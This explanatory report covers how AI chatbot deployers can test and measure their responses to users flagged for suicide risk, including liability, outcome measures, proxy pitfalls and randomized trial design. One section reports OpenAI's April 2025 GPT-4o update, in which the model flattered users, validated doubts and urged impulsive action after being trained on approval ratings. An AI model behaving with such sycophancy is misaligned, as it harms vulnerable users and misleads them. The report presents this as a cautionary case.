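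But a test can also prove that the company knew about a safer option. California law allows a jury to find a product's design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and the jury may consider whether a safer design was feasible. If one arm of the test performed better, that is strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. The evidence would be especially damaging if the company had kept the worse reply because users stayed longer, or had waited months to switch. It is disputed whether chatbots count as products under product liability law, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots.

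Even a test that finds one reply more harmful than another may help the company defend a lawsuit. Suppose 30 in every 100,000 users who get the worse reply suffer serious harm, compared with 20 in every 100,000 who get the better one. The worse reply then accounts for about 10 of the 30 harms, or a third. If this were its only evidence, a family that had to prove the reply more likely than not caused a particular death would fail. The worse reply would have to more than double the risk for the average effect alone to prove causation. Details of the conversation could still strengthen the family's case, and a company that had ignored the finding could face punitive damages for conscious disregard of users' safety.

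These risks give companies a reason to measure only whether the assistant followed its rules, and to say little about the results. Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal sensitivity already limits what AI companies share with one another. Avoiding trials also carries legal risk, because a plaintiff can argue that a company with hundreds of millions of users should have checked whether its crisis response worked.

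A deployer can reduce the danger by deciding before the trial what result would make it switch everyone to the better reply, and how soon. A consent form can't solve the problem, because the Common Rule bars consent language that makes participants appear to give up their legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence. FDA authorisation might offer more protection, which is one reason Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen worried at the November meeting that companies would use it to shield themselves.

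Users' records also need protection, because a court could demand to know who was in the trial and what they wrote. HHS can issue a certificate of confidentiality even for research without federal funding. The certificate generally prevents researchers from disclosing identifiable information in legal proceedings without the participant's consent. It wouldn't let the company hide that one of its replies had done worse.

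## What should be measured besides whether the model followed its rules?

A deployer should find out what happens to flagged users after they read the reply, especially whether they reach another person and whether their suicidal thoughts ease over the following days. It should also count the people the reply harms. Compliance scores help keep bad replies away from users, but two replies that follow the same rules can have different effects. Suicide attempts and deaths matter most, but they are rare and slow to appear in records, so most tests have to rely on measures that are easier to count. Clicks, ratings and return visits are the most likely to mislead, although they are the easiest to count.

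### What a compliance score leaves out

For its October 2025 update, OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader scored the new model 91% compliant, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to provoke bad replies, so failures should be less common in ordinary use than in these tests.

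OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies on suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. It gives no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The test conversations imitated high-risk cases. The post reports users' reactions only for everyday chats, where people had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the new safety summaries.

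The value of a compliance score also depends on the quality of the rules. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which means two experts would disagree about roughly one reply in four. A model could follow every one of its deployer's rules and still give many replies that a competent clinician would reject. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants at the Partnership on AI workshop in March 2026 broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to measure their own models against their own rules. Outside testers may grade more strictly. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. But an independent benchmark still grades replies and doesn't measure how users fared.

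In Koko's 2019 trial, both arms displayed the same list of crisis services, so a grader checking for a suitable referral would have given them the same score. Yet more people in the treatment arm said they had used a service. Satisfaction ratings didn't reveal this difference either. Nearly three-quarters of users told Jaroszewski and colleagues that the chatbot had done a good job of helping them, with no significant difference between the arms. People who had used a service were somewhat more likely to rate the chatbot good (79.2%, against 70.2% of the others). But a nine-point difference in use between the arms, multiplied by a nine-point difference in ratings, would change the share of good ratings by less than one percentage point, far too little to detect in 652 answers.

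### From a click to a death

The table starts with the outcome that is easiest to count and ends with the one that matters most. The frequencies come from trials described earlier, so they give only a rough idea of what a deployer would see.

| Outcome | How and when to measure it | How common it is | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on a crisis line's number | App logs, within minutes | 4% of views in the American search campaign; about a third of those who finished the Dutch trial | The user may hang up, or may phone someone else without clicking |
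| Actual contact with a crisis line or another person | Call counts, or a question a day or two later | 39.8% of Koko's control users who answered | People may say yes to please, and many never answer |
| Change in distress during the conversation | The same rating at the start and the end | Most users could show some change | Distress often eases anyway, and people who leave give no second rating |
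| Suicidal thoughts | A validated scale, days to months later | About 60% of the adolescents in the small crisis-planning trial still had them | People hide them, and they rise and fall within hours |
| Self-harm or suicide attempts | Health records, over 6 to 18 months | 3.1% in 18 months with usual care in Simon's trial | Records leave out injuries that nobody treated |
| Death by suicide | Death registers, after a year or more | 45 of 18,644 patients in Simon's trial | Too few deaths to compare the arms |

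A deployer's logs show whether a user clicked a crisis line's phone link, but not whether anyone answered the call. The deployer could give each arm of the test its own phone link and ask the crisis line how many calls came through each, and how many lasted more than a minute. The crisis line wouldn't have to identify any callers. This would still miss people who dial the number by hand or talk to a friend, so the deployer should also ask users whether they have talked to anyone about how they felt. That question is clearer than Koko's, which asked whether people had "tried" a resource.

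Counting only crisis-line use would miss most of what people do. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Knorr and Ammerman (2025) spent a month following 94 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. An app reminded them of crisis services every time they reported such thoughts, but only four said they had decided to use one.

Software that judges a user's distress from the text of a conversation, without asking the user, can miss suicidal thoughts because people often don't mention suicide unless someone brings it up. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, a language model that used people's written answers to estimate how much support they needed was especially likely to miss suicidality. It did significantly better once the researchers added a direct question about suicide. Software that relies on the text alone could therefore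 record an improvement when a user has only stopped talking about suicide.

Suicidal thoughts are probably the best main outcome for most tests, because they are common enough to compare and closer to what matters than a click. Clinicians already have scales for measuring them. The best known, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, gives clinicians a common way to describe how severe a person's risk is. Using an established scale also prevents a company from writing a question that makes its product look good.

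It is hard to choose when to ask users how they are doing. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move toward crisis and back toward stability within one conversation, so a single rating the next day depends partly on luck. Researchers usually ask often. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* prompted participants four times a day for 21 days, then asked them every week for a year whether they had attempted suicide. Few chat app users would tolerate 84 prompts in three weeks, but a deployer with many flagged users could ask each of them once, at a random time in the following week, and the ups and downs would average out across users.

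Health records let researchers measure outcomes without anyone having to answer questions. The protocol for Simon's trial, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, could rely on clinical records and insurance claims because the health systems already knew who their patients were. A deployer often has little more than an email address. It would need users' names and their permission to search records, so it could realistically use this method only for people who had signed up in advance.

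Deaths are too rare to be the main outcome. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) counts 516,790 suicides in the United States from 2014 to 2024, which is about 47,000 a year, or roughly 14 for every 100,000 people. Flagged users are surely at higher risk, but even among Simon's patients, all of whom had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm, about one in 400 died by suicide in 18 months. A deployer should still investigate every death it hears about, because the transcript may reveal a dangerous reply that would not show up in averages.

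### When a proxy is good enough

A click is worth counting only if more clicks lead to more people getting help. It isn't enough that people who click do better than people who don't, because those who click may already have wanted help. The new response has to improve the real outcome by way of the proxy, without doing much good or harm by other routes. In symbols:

change in the real outcome = a × b + c

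Here a is the number of extra clicks, b is the benefit from each *extra* click, and c is the new response's effect on people by any other route. If c is close to zero and b is known, clicks are a fair substitute. If either is uncertain, clicks can rise while users end up worse off.

Suppose a deployer makes its crisis-line banner much larger. It gets more taps, many out of curiosity or by accident, but it also pushes a suggestion to contact a friend off the screen. These figures are invented and assume that nobody talks to both a responder and a friend.

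| Of 100,000 flagged users | Old banner | Larger banner |
|---|---|---|
| Click the number | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Talk to a responder | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Talk to a friend or relative | 3,000 | 2,800 |
| Talk to anyone | 4,000 | 3,900 |

Clicks rose by half, but 100 fewer people talked to anyone. With the old banner, one click in four led to a conversation with a responder, so a company that looked only at clicks would have expected the 2,000 extra clicks to produce 500 more of these conversations. They produced 100, because the extra clickers were less interested in calling (b was 0.05, not 0.25), and 200 people who would have talked to a friend did not (c was −200).

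Clicks are a reasonable measure for a narrow repair, such as fixing a phone link that fails on some devices, because the repair hardly affects anything else. But when the change is to how the assistant talks, clicks are a poor measure, because a warmer or colder reply can affect users in many ways that don't involve a link.

Even answered calls, which are much closer to real help than clicks, may not be a reliable measure of lives saved. In *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026) found that the states whose call centres had the largest gaps in capacity answered more calls after the American crisis line switched to the three-digit number 988 in July 2022. They detected no fall in suicides in those states, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest fall in the short run.

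Patel, Liu and Jena reached a more hopeful conclusion in a letter in *JAMA*. They projected the suicide trend since 1999 forward and compared it with the actual number of suicides among people aged 15 to 34. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*, they expected 39,901 suicides between the launch and December 2024, and there were 35,529. In the ten states where answered calls grew most, calls rose by 146.2% and suicides fell by 18.2%. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) describes the national difference as 4,372 lives saved. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths among teens* (2026) points out that the researchers can't say for certain that 988 was the only cause.

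Comparing deaths with a projection counts everything else that changed after mid-2022, including the fading of the pandemic, as an effect of 988. The comparison between states is more informative, but states that answered many more calls may also have spent more on other care. But if an easy number helped people everywhere, Hansen and colleagues could have missed the benefit because they looked for differences between states. The two studies also cover different ages. Whether 988 has reduced deaths is still an open question. A deployer that sends more people to a crisis line can therefore claim that more of them talked to a trained person, which is worth something, but not that it has prevented deaths.

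### Does asking about suicidal thoughts do harm?

A deployer has to ask people how they are to learn much more than who clicked, and many reviewers fear that asking is dangerous. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

The evidence doesn't support the fear that asking people about suicide or self-harm will hurt them. Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier, in *What's the harm in asking*, reviewed 17 studies and pooled eight that compared people who were asked with people who weren't. They found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury or distress, but said more high-quality trials are needed to settle the question. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017), which covers 13 articles, also found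 no significant harm.

*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) found small benefits from asking across 18 studies. Suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower. The lack of harm is better established than the benefit, because at least part of the fall in thoughts comes from comparing the same people before and after the questions, and people who join such a study at a bad time may improve anyway.

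An average can also hide people who react badly. In interviews reported in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some participants said that repeated phone surveys helped them put their suicidal thoughts in perspective, while others said the thoughts became more frequent or more intense. Most of the people in this research had also agreed to answer questions about suicide, and nobody has shown that an unexpected message from a software company is equally harmless. A notification on a shared phone could also reveal the crisis to somebody else, so it should say something neutral like "How are you today?" and the rest should appear only inside the app. The app should show a crisis line beside the questions and let the user skip them.

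Even harmless questions may change what people do. Koko's trial could not separate the effect of its text from the effect of asking users about their intentions. A deployer therefore has to ask both groups in a trial the same questions at the same times.

### Hidden thoughts and missing answers

People who do answer may not tell the truth, especially if they fear what will follow. Knorr and Ammerman's participants received three surveys a day. If they rated active suicidal thoughts at 3 or higher on a five-point scale, a researcher tried to phone them within 12 hours. Of the 81 people who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) later admitted they had hidden or understated those thoughts at least once.

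The most common reason for considering this was not wanting the call. About half feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared being forced into hospital, even though the researchers had explained beforehand that survey answers alone would never bring the emergency services. The researchers didn't send emergency services to any of the 33 people they assessed.

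If a response leads users to conceal suicidal thoughts, the test results can make it look as though those thoughts have gone away. Suppose a deployer compares a response that may alert a relative with one that doesn't, and that 400 of the 1,000 users in each arm still have suicidal thoughts a week later. If 60% of those 400 conceal them in the alert arm, 160 will report them. If 20% conceal them in the other arm, 320 will report them. The alert will seem to have halved suicidal thoughts, when it only made users more likely to conceal them.

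The deployer could promise that answers to the follow-up will never trigger an alert, but then it may learn that someone is in danger and do nothing. Knorr and Ammerman's participants were divided about this. Of the 43 who made suggestions, 23 said they would be fully comfortable reporting suicidal thoughts only if certain safety measures, such as the phone call or a visit from emergency services, were not used. Seven said that information about available help encouraged them to be honest. Automatically showing the crisis line to anyone who reports suicidal thoughts, with no call, is a reasonable compromise for a low-risk comparison, even though few people will use the line. Whatever the deployer decides, it has to tell users before they answer.

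An evaluation shouldn't put much weight on whether people say the response helped. About 68% of the participants who had taken a call believed it had reduced their suicidal thinking at least a little, but their surveys from the time show much less benefit. After a worse-than-usual rating, the next score averaged 4.95 with a call and 5.22 without one, on a scale from 4 to 20. Negative feelings didn't clearly change, and people who had been in an average or good mood were less cheerful after a call than at similar moments without one. The researchers didn't assign the calls at random, and some of the relief may have passed before the next survey, so this doesn't prove that the calls did little. Still, people seem to remember more benefit than they recorded at the time.

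Many users will never answer. At Koko, 59% didn't, and 50.6% of them had been classed as high-risk, compared with 45.8% of those who answered. If 41% of a deployer's users answer, and 20% of those who answer report suicidal thoughts, the true share among all users could be from 8% (if none of the silent users have such thoughts) to 67% (if all of them do). Random assignment doesn't solve this, because an upsetting reply can look safer than it is if it drives away the users who got worse. The same can happen when users withdraw their data.

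One remedy is to choose a few hundred users at random from those who did not respond and try much harder to reach them, with reminders and a voucher like the French trial's. Their answers can then represent those of the other nonrespondents. A large difference in response rates between the arms means the comparison may be unreliable, and it may also mean that one reply drove people away.

### The ChatGPT update that users preferred

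In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well on nearly everything the company measured. The release is a clear warning against judging responses by whether users like them and come back.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company tested such updates. It ran automated evaluations and safety checks, had experienced staff try the model, and then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users liked the new version and, according to employees quoted by Khaleej Times, were more likely to return every day. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users. It had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

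OpenAI's update reached everyone by Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It later called the launch "the wrong call". The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because the restored March version was also one that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

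The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and then judged it on the same kind of data. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test of approval. Approval is also a poor guide to whether advice is good. Platformer describes a study in which people gave higher ratings to chatbots that endorsed their behaviour, trusted them more, and said they were more likely to ask them for advice in future.

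The test also averaged results across all users. If 100,000 people try a new version for a week and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning, that is 150 people. Even if half of them hated the new replies, the overall approval rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A deployer that wants to know how an update affects people in crisis has to analyze their results separately.

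OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and has said that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. But OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company still pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Khaleej Times reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

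A deployer shouldn't use return visits to choose between crisis responses at all, though they may be a sensible measure for a spreadsheet tool. A user in crisis may come back because the assistant helped, or because they have stopped talking to anyone else. A user who doesn't come back may have found a therapist, lost trust in the assistant, or died.

### Harms to count in every arm

A response can help most people and still hurt some, so a deployer should decide beforehand which harms to look for, and should count them in the control arm too.

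The simplest outcome to count is how many users leave the conversation straight after the reply. Some will have left to phone somebody, but others will have given up. If more users leave in one arm of the trial without a rise in calls or contact with friends, that arm's reply is probably putting people off.

Some users keep using the assistant but stop confiding in it. To detect this, the deployer can compare how often users in each arm mention suicidal thoughts again over the following months. Fewer mentions could mean that people feel better or that they have learned to hide these thoughts. The follow-up questions can help tell these apart, as long as users believe that their answers won't trigger an alert. A user who feels no better but no longer tells the assistant has lost a place to talk about it, even if the assistant was a poor confidant.

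Unwanted police contact won't appear in the deployer's logs, because it happens after the user calls a crisis line or a worried relative calls the emergency services. Koko told its users that less than 1% of crisis-line calls lead to a police visit. At that rate, a response that produced 10,000 extra calls could lead to up to 100 visits. Some would save lives, but others could be frightening or worse. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that emergency intervention is often fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. The deployer should ask users in the follow-up whether anyone sent help they didn't want, and ask partner crisis lines how many calls led to police visits.

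Dependence takes longer to appear. OpenAI found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse outcomes, and that people who saw the AI as a friend were more likely to be affected. Lonely or unwell people may use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. A randomized comparison could show whether it did. If a reply that keeps the conversation going leads people to spend more hours with the assistant and fewer with friends a month later, that should count against the reply. OpenAI's compliance score for conversations about emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97% with the October 2025 update, but this only means that the model gave the intended answers more often, and users may be no less reliant than before.

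A response may work well on average but badly for a particular group. Teenagers, LGBTQ+ people, veterans and people with a past suicide attempt are all at higher risk, and they may have different reasons to distrust a referral. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, younger participants and those from sexual minorities were more likely to consider hiding their thoughts. A deployer often won't know who belongs to which group, and inferring it from private messages would itself be harmful, so the deployer should ask users which groups they belong to in the follow-up and let them decline to answer.

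The deployer should also name the groups in advance. If it checks ten groups at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a difference by luck alone (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the checks are independent). A bad result in a group that the deployer had not planned to examine is a reason to run another test. If the result is an increase in suicide attempts, the deployer should stop using that response for that group in the meantime.

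## How would a randomized test be designed and stopped safely?

Suppose a deployer wants to know whether its assistant should start offering safety plans. The deployer could keep its current crisis response for every flagged adult and invite a random half of them to make a short safety plan as well. On fairly hopeful assumptions, about 17,600 flagged users would be enough to show whether the invitation leads more people to get help. A deployer as large as OpenAI could enrol that many in a day. But the trial would be far too small to show whether the invitation prevents suicide attempts, and it could easily miss a rise in them. The deployer should therefore enrol people slowly and give an outside board the power to stop the trial.

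### What both groups get

Every flagged user in the trial immediately gets the current supportive reply and the crisis line's number, and existing features such as alerts to a trusted contact keep working. In the offer arm, the user also sees an invitation below the number to make a safety plan, which they can dismiss with a tap. The number comes first, unlike in Koko's crisis trial, because some people will give up on the plan halfway.

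If a control user asks for help with a safety plan, the assistant gives it. This makes a difference between the groups slightly harder to detect, but refusing would take away help that the user could have had before the trial. For the same reason, the deployer has to run the trial before it launches the feature.

The evidence on safety plans leaves enough doubt to justify the trial. Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, pooled 23 trials that counted repeat attempts among adults who had already attempted suicide. The odds of another attempt were 28% lower with a brief intervention than without one (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). But such interventions usually involve a clinician or another trained person. According to the review *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially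 vulnerable populations*, safety planning appeared to work better as part of a wider programme than alone. For children and adolescents, Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found five studies of safety planning alone. Together, these showed no reduction in suicidal thoughts or attempts, which is another reason to begin with adults.

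Some researchers give the control group a dummy programme so that both groups spend the same time on something. Torok, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of a therapeutic smartphone application on suicidal ideation*, built a second app that looked like the real one but contained only general lifestyle information. This helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of having something to do. A deployer should not copy this design, because it would give suicidal people a pointless task. The deployer also only needs to decide whether to add the invitation to what users already get.

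### Whom to assign, and when

The software should randomise users, not conversations. If it randomised each conversation separately, someone might make a safety plan in the treatment arm on Monday and land in the control arm on Wednesday with the plan still on their phone. Researchers couldn't then attribute a suicide attempt on Friday to either arm. People who write every day would also be counted many times. Randomising users is still imperfect, since one person may have two accounts and the software can't recognise someone who isn't logged in. The deployer can exclude logged-out users from the trial and give them the current response.

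Assigning whole regions makes sense when one person's treatment affects other people. A new banner might, for example, send so many callers to a crisis line that everyone waits longer. The invitation would lead fewer than 300 extra people to contact a service over the whole trial, so longer waits are not a serious risk here. Assigning regions also makes the results less precise, as Gould's trial with 17 crisis centres showed. Suppose the deployer assigned the 50 American states, with about 350 users in each, and 1% of the variation in outcomes lay between states. The 17,600 users would then provide as much information as about 3,900 individually assigned users.

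The deployer also has to choose between assigning people to an arm when they sign up and waiting until the classifier flags them. At Koko, where Jaroszewski and colleagues had to randomize at sign-up, both arms had the same app until the flag. That is harder to guarantee with an AI assistant. If the model's instructions for the offer arm mention safety plans from the first day, the model may talk about distress differently before anyone is flagged. Users in the two arms may then confide different things, and the classifier may flag different kinds of people in each.

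It is better to assign each user at their first flag and give the model the extra instruction only then. The software can also balance the arms by how serious the user's message was. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the protocol for Simon's trial of the online skills programme, describes similar balancing based on patients' answers about thoughts of death or self-harm. Each user keeps the same assignment for the whole trial. Later flags can't decide who is in the trial, because the invitation may change how much people confide. If the assignment software fails, the user gets the current response.

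Researchers often exclude the people at greatest risk. Torok and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past month. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) surveyed a panel of scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people who had been suicidal. Of the 21 who answered, 19 said that researchers should not exclude people solely because their risk is high. But if a user says they have just hurt themselves, the software should show them the emergency response instead of a form, and postpone random assignment until a later flag, if there is one.

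### How many people

A week after the flag, the app asks users in both arms whether they have had suicidal thoughts since then, which is the main outcome, and whether they have contacted a crisis line or another service. The number of people needed in each arm to compare two percentages is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate expected with the current response and p₂ is the rate expected with the invitation. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level). The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power).

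Suppose the invitation raises the share of people who contact a service from 40% to 45%. The part in square brackets is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.4875, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The first part of the formula is about 7.85, so n is about 1,530. All the rates in the table are assumed.

| Outcome | Current response | With the invitation | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a service within a week | 40% | 45% | about 1,530 |
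| Suicide attempt within six months | 1.0% | 0.8% | about 35,000 |
| Death by suicide within six months | 0.020% | 0.016% | about 1.8 million |

The formula depends only on the percentages, so 1,530 people per arm would also be enough for the main outcome if the share with no suicidal thoughts rose from 40% to 45%. Studying rare outcomes takes so many people because few of them have the outcome. The assumed death rate may be too low, since about 0.08% of the patients in Simon's trial died by suicide per six months. Even at that rate, detecting a one-fifth reduction would take about 440,000 people per arm.

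The size of the expected effect matters even more, because the formula squares it. If the invitation cut attempts from 1.0% to 0.9%, the trial would need about 148,000 people per arm, more than four times as many as for a cut to 0.8%. An optimistic guess therefore produces a trial that is too small. The gain of five percentage points is optimistic, because an invitation can do little for people who decline it. If 30% of users made a plan, their contact with services would have to rise by almost 17 points to produce a five-point gain overall.

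A deployer should base the sample size on the smallest effect that would change its decision, rather than the effect it hopes for. Simon's team asked health system leaders, who said they were unlikely to adopt an outreach programme unless it cut suicide attempts by a quarter. That programme would have needed staff to run it, whereas an invitation in an app costs almost nothing, so even a small benefit would be worth having. Detecting a small benefit takes a larger trial, with about 9,500 people per arm for a gain of two percentage points in contact with services.

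### Missing answers and false flags

These figures assume that everyone answers the follow-up and that everyone flagged is in crisis. If only 41% answer, as at Koko, the deployer must enrol about 3,730 people per arm to get 1,530 answers.

Suppose also that 65% of the deployer's flagged users are in crisis, about the share who acknowledged it at Koko, and that the invitation helps only them. A 5-point gain among them is then a 3.25-point gain among all flagged users. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the test needs about 2.4 times as many answers (1/0.65²).

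| Assumption | Answers needed per arm | Flagged users to enrol per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is in crisis and everyone answers | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| 41% answer | 1,530 | 3,730 |
| 65% are in crisis | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 65% are in crisis and 41% answer | 3,600 | 8,800 |

The 17,600 users in the last row are the total for both arms. If the gain were two points instead of five, the same two problems would raise that total to roughly 110,000.

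The factor of 2.4 applies when wrongly flagged users have the outcome about as often as everyone else, as was roughly true of service use at Koko. But people who are not in crisis hardly ever attempt suicide. When suicide attempts are the outcome, wrongly flagged users therefore add few events, and the required sample size grows only about 1.5 times, from 35,000 to 54,000 per arm.

A stricter classifier would reduce the dilution but would also exclude people in crisis who express themselves less clearly. The deployer can instead score how likely each user is to be in crisis, using only messages written before random assignment, and plan a separate analysis of high-scoring users. The comparison stays fair because the invitation can't have affected those earlier messages. If the scores were perfect, the trial would need about 2,350 answers per arm instead of 3,600.

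Enrolling more people makes up for the precision lost to dropout, but not for the bias. In Torok's trial, 48% of the people given the real app did not complete the final survey, against 40% of those given the dummy. van Spijker, Werner-Seidler and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking*, lost 46% of participants within six weeks and 66% within a year. Those who dropped out had been more depressed and anxious at the start. Losses this high are not inevitable, since Homan and colleagues found an average of 18%. If the deployer matched that average, it could enrol 4,400 people per arm instead of 8,800, and the result would be more believable. It may therefore do better to put its effort into following up the people already enrolled than into enrolling more.

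### Counting everyone in their original arm

At the end of the trial, a deployer who compares only the people who finished a plan with the control arm will probably get a flattering result, because people who finish differ from people who don't. Van Spijker's trial compared a six-week online course for suicidal thoughts with a course on healthy living, and the two groups did equally well overall. But among people who completed at least four of the six modules, those on the suicide course had improved more by the end. That could mean the course helped those people, or that people it wasn't helping had given up earlier.

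The main analysis should count everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, including people who dismissed the invitation, closed the app or never saw the invitation because of a bug. This measures the effect of adding the invitation, which is the change the deployer is considering. The deployer should also record how many people made a safety plan. If hardly anyone did, finding no difference between the arms would reveal little about the effect of safety plans.

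Some control users may feel let down if they learn that others got something extra. Simon, Shortreed and DeBar (2021), in *Zelen design clinical trials*, list this as one reason to randomize people before asking whether they want what they were assigned. A deployer can announce its tests in general terms without telling a user in crisis that they have just been randomly assigned not to receive something.

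### Showing that a new reply is no worse

A deployer may want a new reply that is shorter, or that its next model can deliver more reliably, without expecting it to work better. It still needs to know that the change won't harm users. A trial that finds no significant difference can't show this, because a small enough trial will find none between almost any two replies. The deployer has to decide beforehand how much worse the new reply could be and still be tolerable, which statisticians call the margin, and then rule out a difference larger than that.

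Suppose 40% of users contact a service under the current reply, and the deployer sets a margin of 2 percentage points. The test needs about 9,400 answers per arm. If contact is 0.5 points lower with the new reply, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 points lower to 0.9 points higher, the new reply passes. If the interval reached 2.4 points lower, the new reply would fail, even though the difference might not be statistically significant.

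False flags are more dangerous in this kind of trial because they make it easier for a deployer to show that nothing has got worse. In a trial meant to show a benefit, they make success harder, so the deployer has a reason to reduce them. If 65% of flagged users were in crisis, a reply that lowered contact by 3 points among those in crisis would lower it by only 1.95 points among all flagged users, which is just inside the margin. The test should therefore also pass among the users whose earlier messages showed the clearest signs of crisis. People who have been suicidal should help to set the margin, because it is in effect the amount of harm the company will accept for its own convenience.

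### Why not send more users to the better arm?

Software companies often use algorithms that send a growing share of users to whichever version is ahead as results come in. This can seem kinder than splitting people evenly until the end. William Thompson proposed the idea for medical treatments in 1933, but statisticians still disagree about using it in medicine. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, quote one statistician who advises "Just Say No" and others who consider such designs superior in both efficiency and ethics. They don't take a side, but they note that much of the criticism applies to only some of the available methods.

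In a crisis trial, the outcomes that matter arrive too late to guide an adaptive algorithm's assignments. If the deployer enrolled all 17,600 users within a week, it would assign the last user before the first follow-up answers came in. The algorithm would have to use a faster measure, such as taps on the invitation, but uptake favored the worse arm in Simon's trial.

Recent statistical methods can handle late outcomes, but only under conditions that a crisis trial may not meet. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) shows that one response-adaptive design keeps its long-run properties despite delays, as long as the delays are unrelated to how patients fare. Someone whose crisis gets worse may well answer late or never. The delay can also differ between arms, as in an HIV treatment example from *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive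 Design with Delayed Outcomes* (2025), where the wait for test results varied with both the patient's treatment and sex.

A change in who is using the assistant can cause errors too. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response adaptive designs for binary responses*, measured how often such changes make an adaptive trial find an effect that isn't there, and proposed a design that resists some of them. For example, an algorithm might be comparing two equally good responses. In the first month, it splits 1,000 users evenly, and 30% in each arm contact a service. In the second month, it gives 800 of the next 1,000 users the new response, and contact rises to 40% in both arms because of a publicity campaign. Over the two months, 36% of people with the new response and 33% of those with the old one contact a service. The new response looks better only because more people got it in the better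 month. Comparing the arms month by month would remove this error, but the algorithm may already have assigned more users to the new response because of it.

Moving from an even split to 70/30 would give only about 3,500 more people in the trial the better arm. For a deployer with hundreds of thousands of flagged users a week, finishing one week earlier would help far more people, and a trial with only two arms usually finishes sooner with an even split.

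### When someone in the trial is in danger

Some people's answers to the follow-up questions will indicate that they are in danger, and the deployer has to decide beforehand how to respond. Nearly all of Nock's panel thought that a member of the research team should contact participants at high risk, and that an automated message was enough for those at low or moderate risk. For imminent risk, 72% wanted a response within 12 hours. The panel split evenly over whether to ask the police for a welfare check. It considered automated referral enough when participants are anonymous. Users of an AI assistant may be only partly anonymous, because the company may have an email address but no name or location.

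People who fear a call from a clinician may hide their thoughts, so users should be able to choose whether to receive one. Torok's team offered a psychologist's call to everyone whose score showed a high risk, but only five people accepted out of 428 offers over three surveys. At that rate, a deployer's clinicians would probably get a few dozen requests during the whole trial and could easily answer each within 12 hours, compared with Torok's limit of 72. But an offer that 99% of people turn down provides little protection, and the deployer should not claim otherwise. Nock's panel agreed unanimously that researchers should tell participants not to rely on the study to keep them safe.

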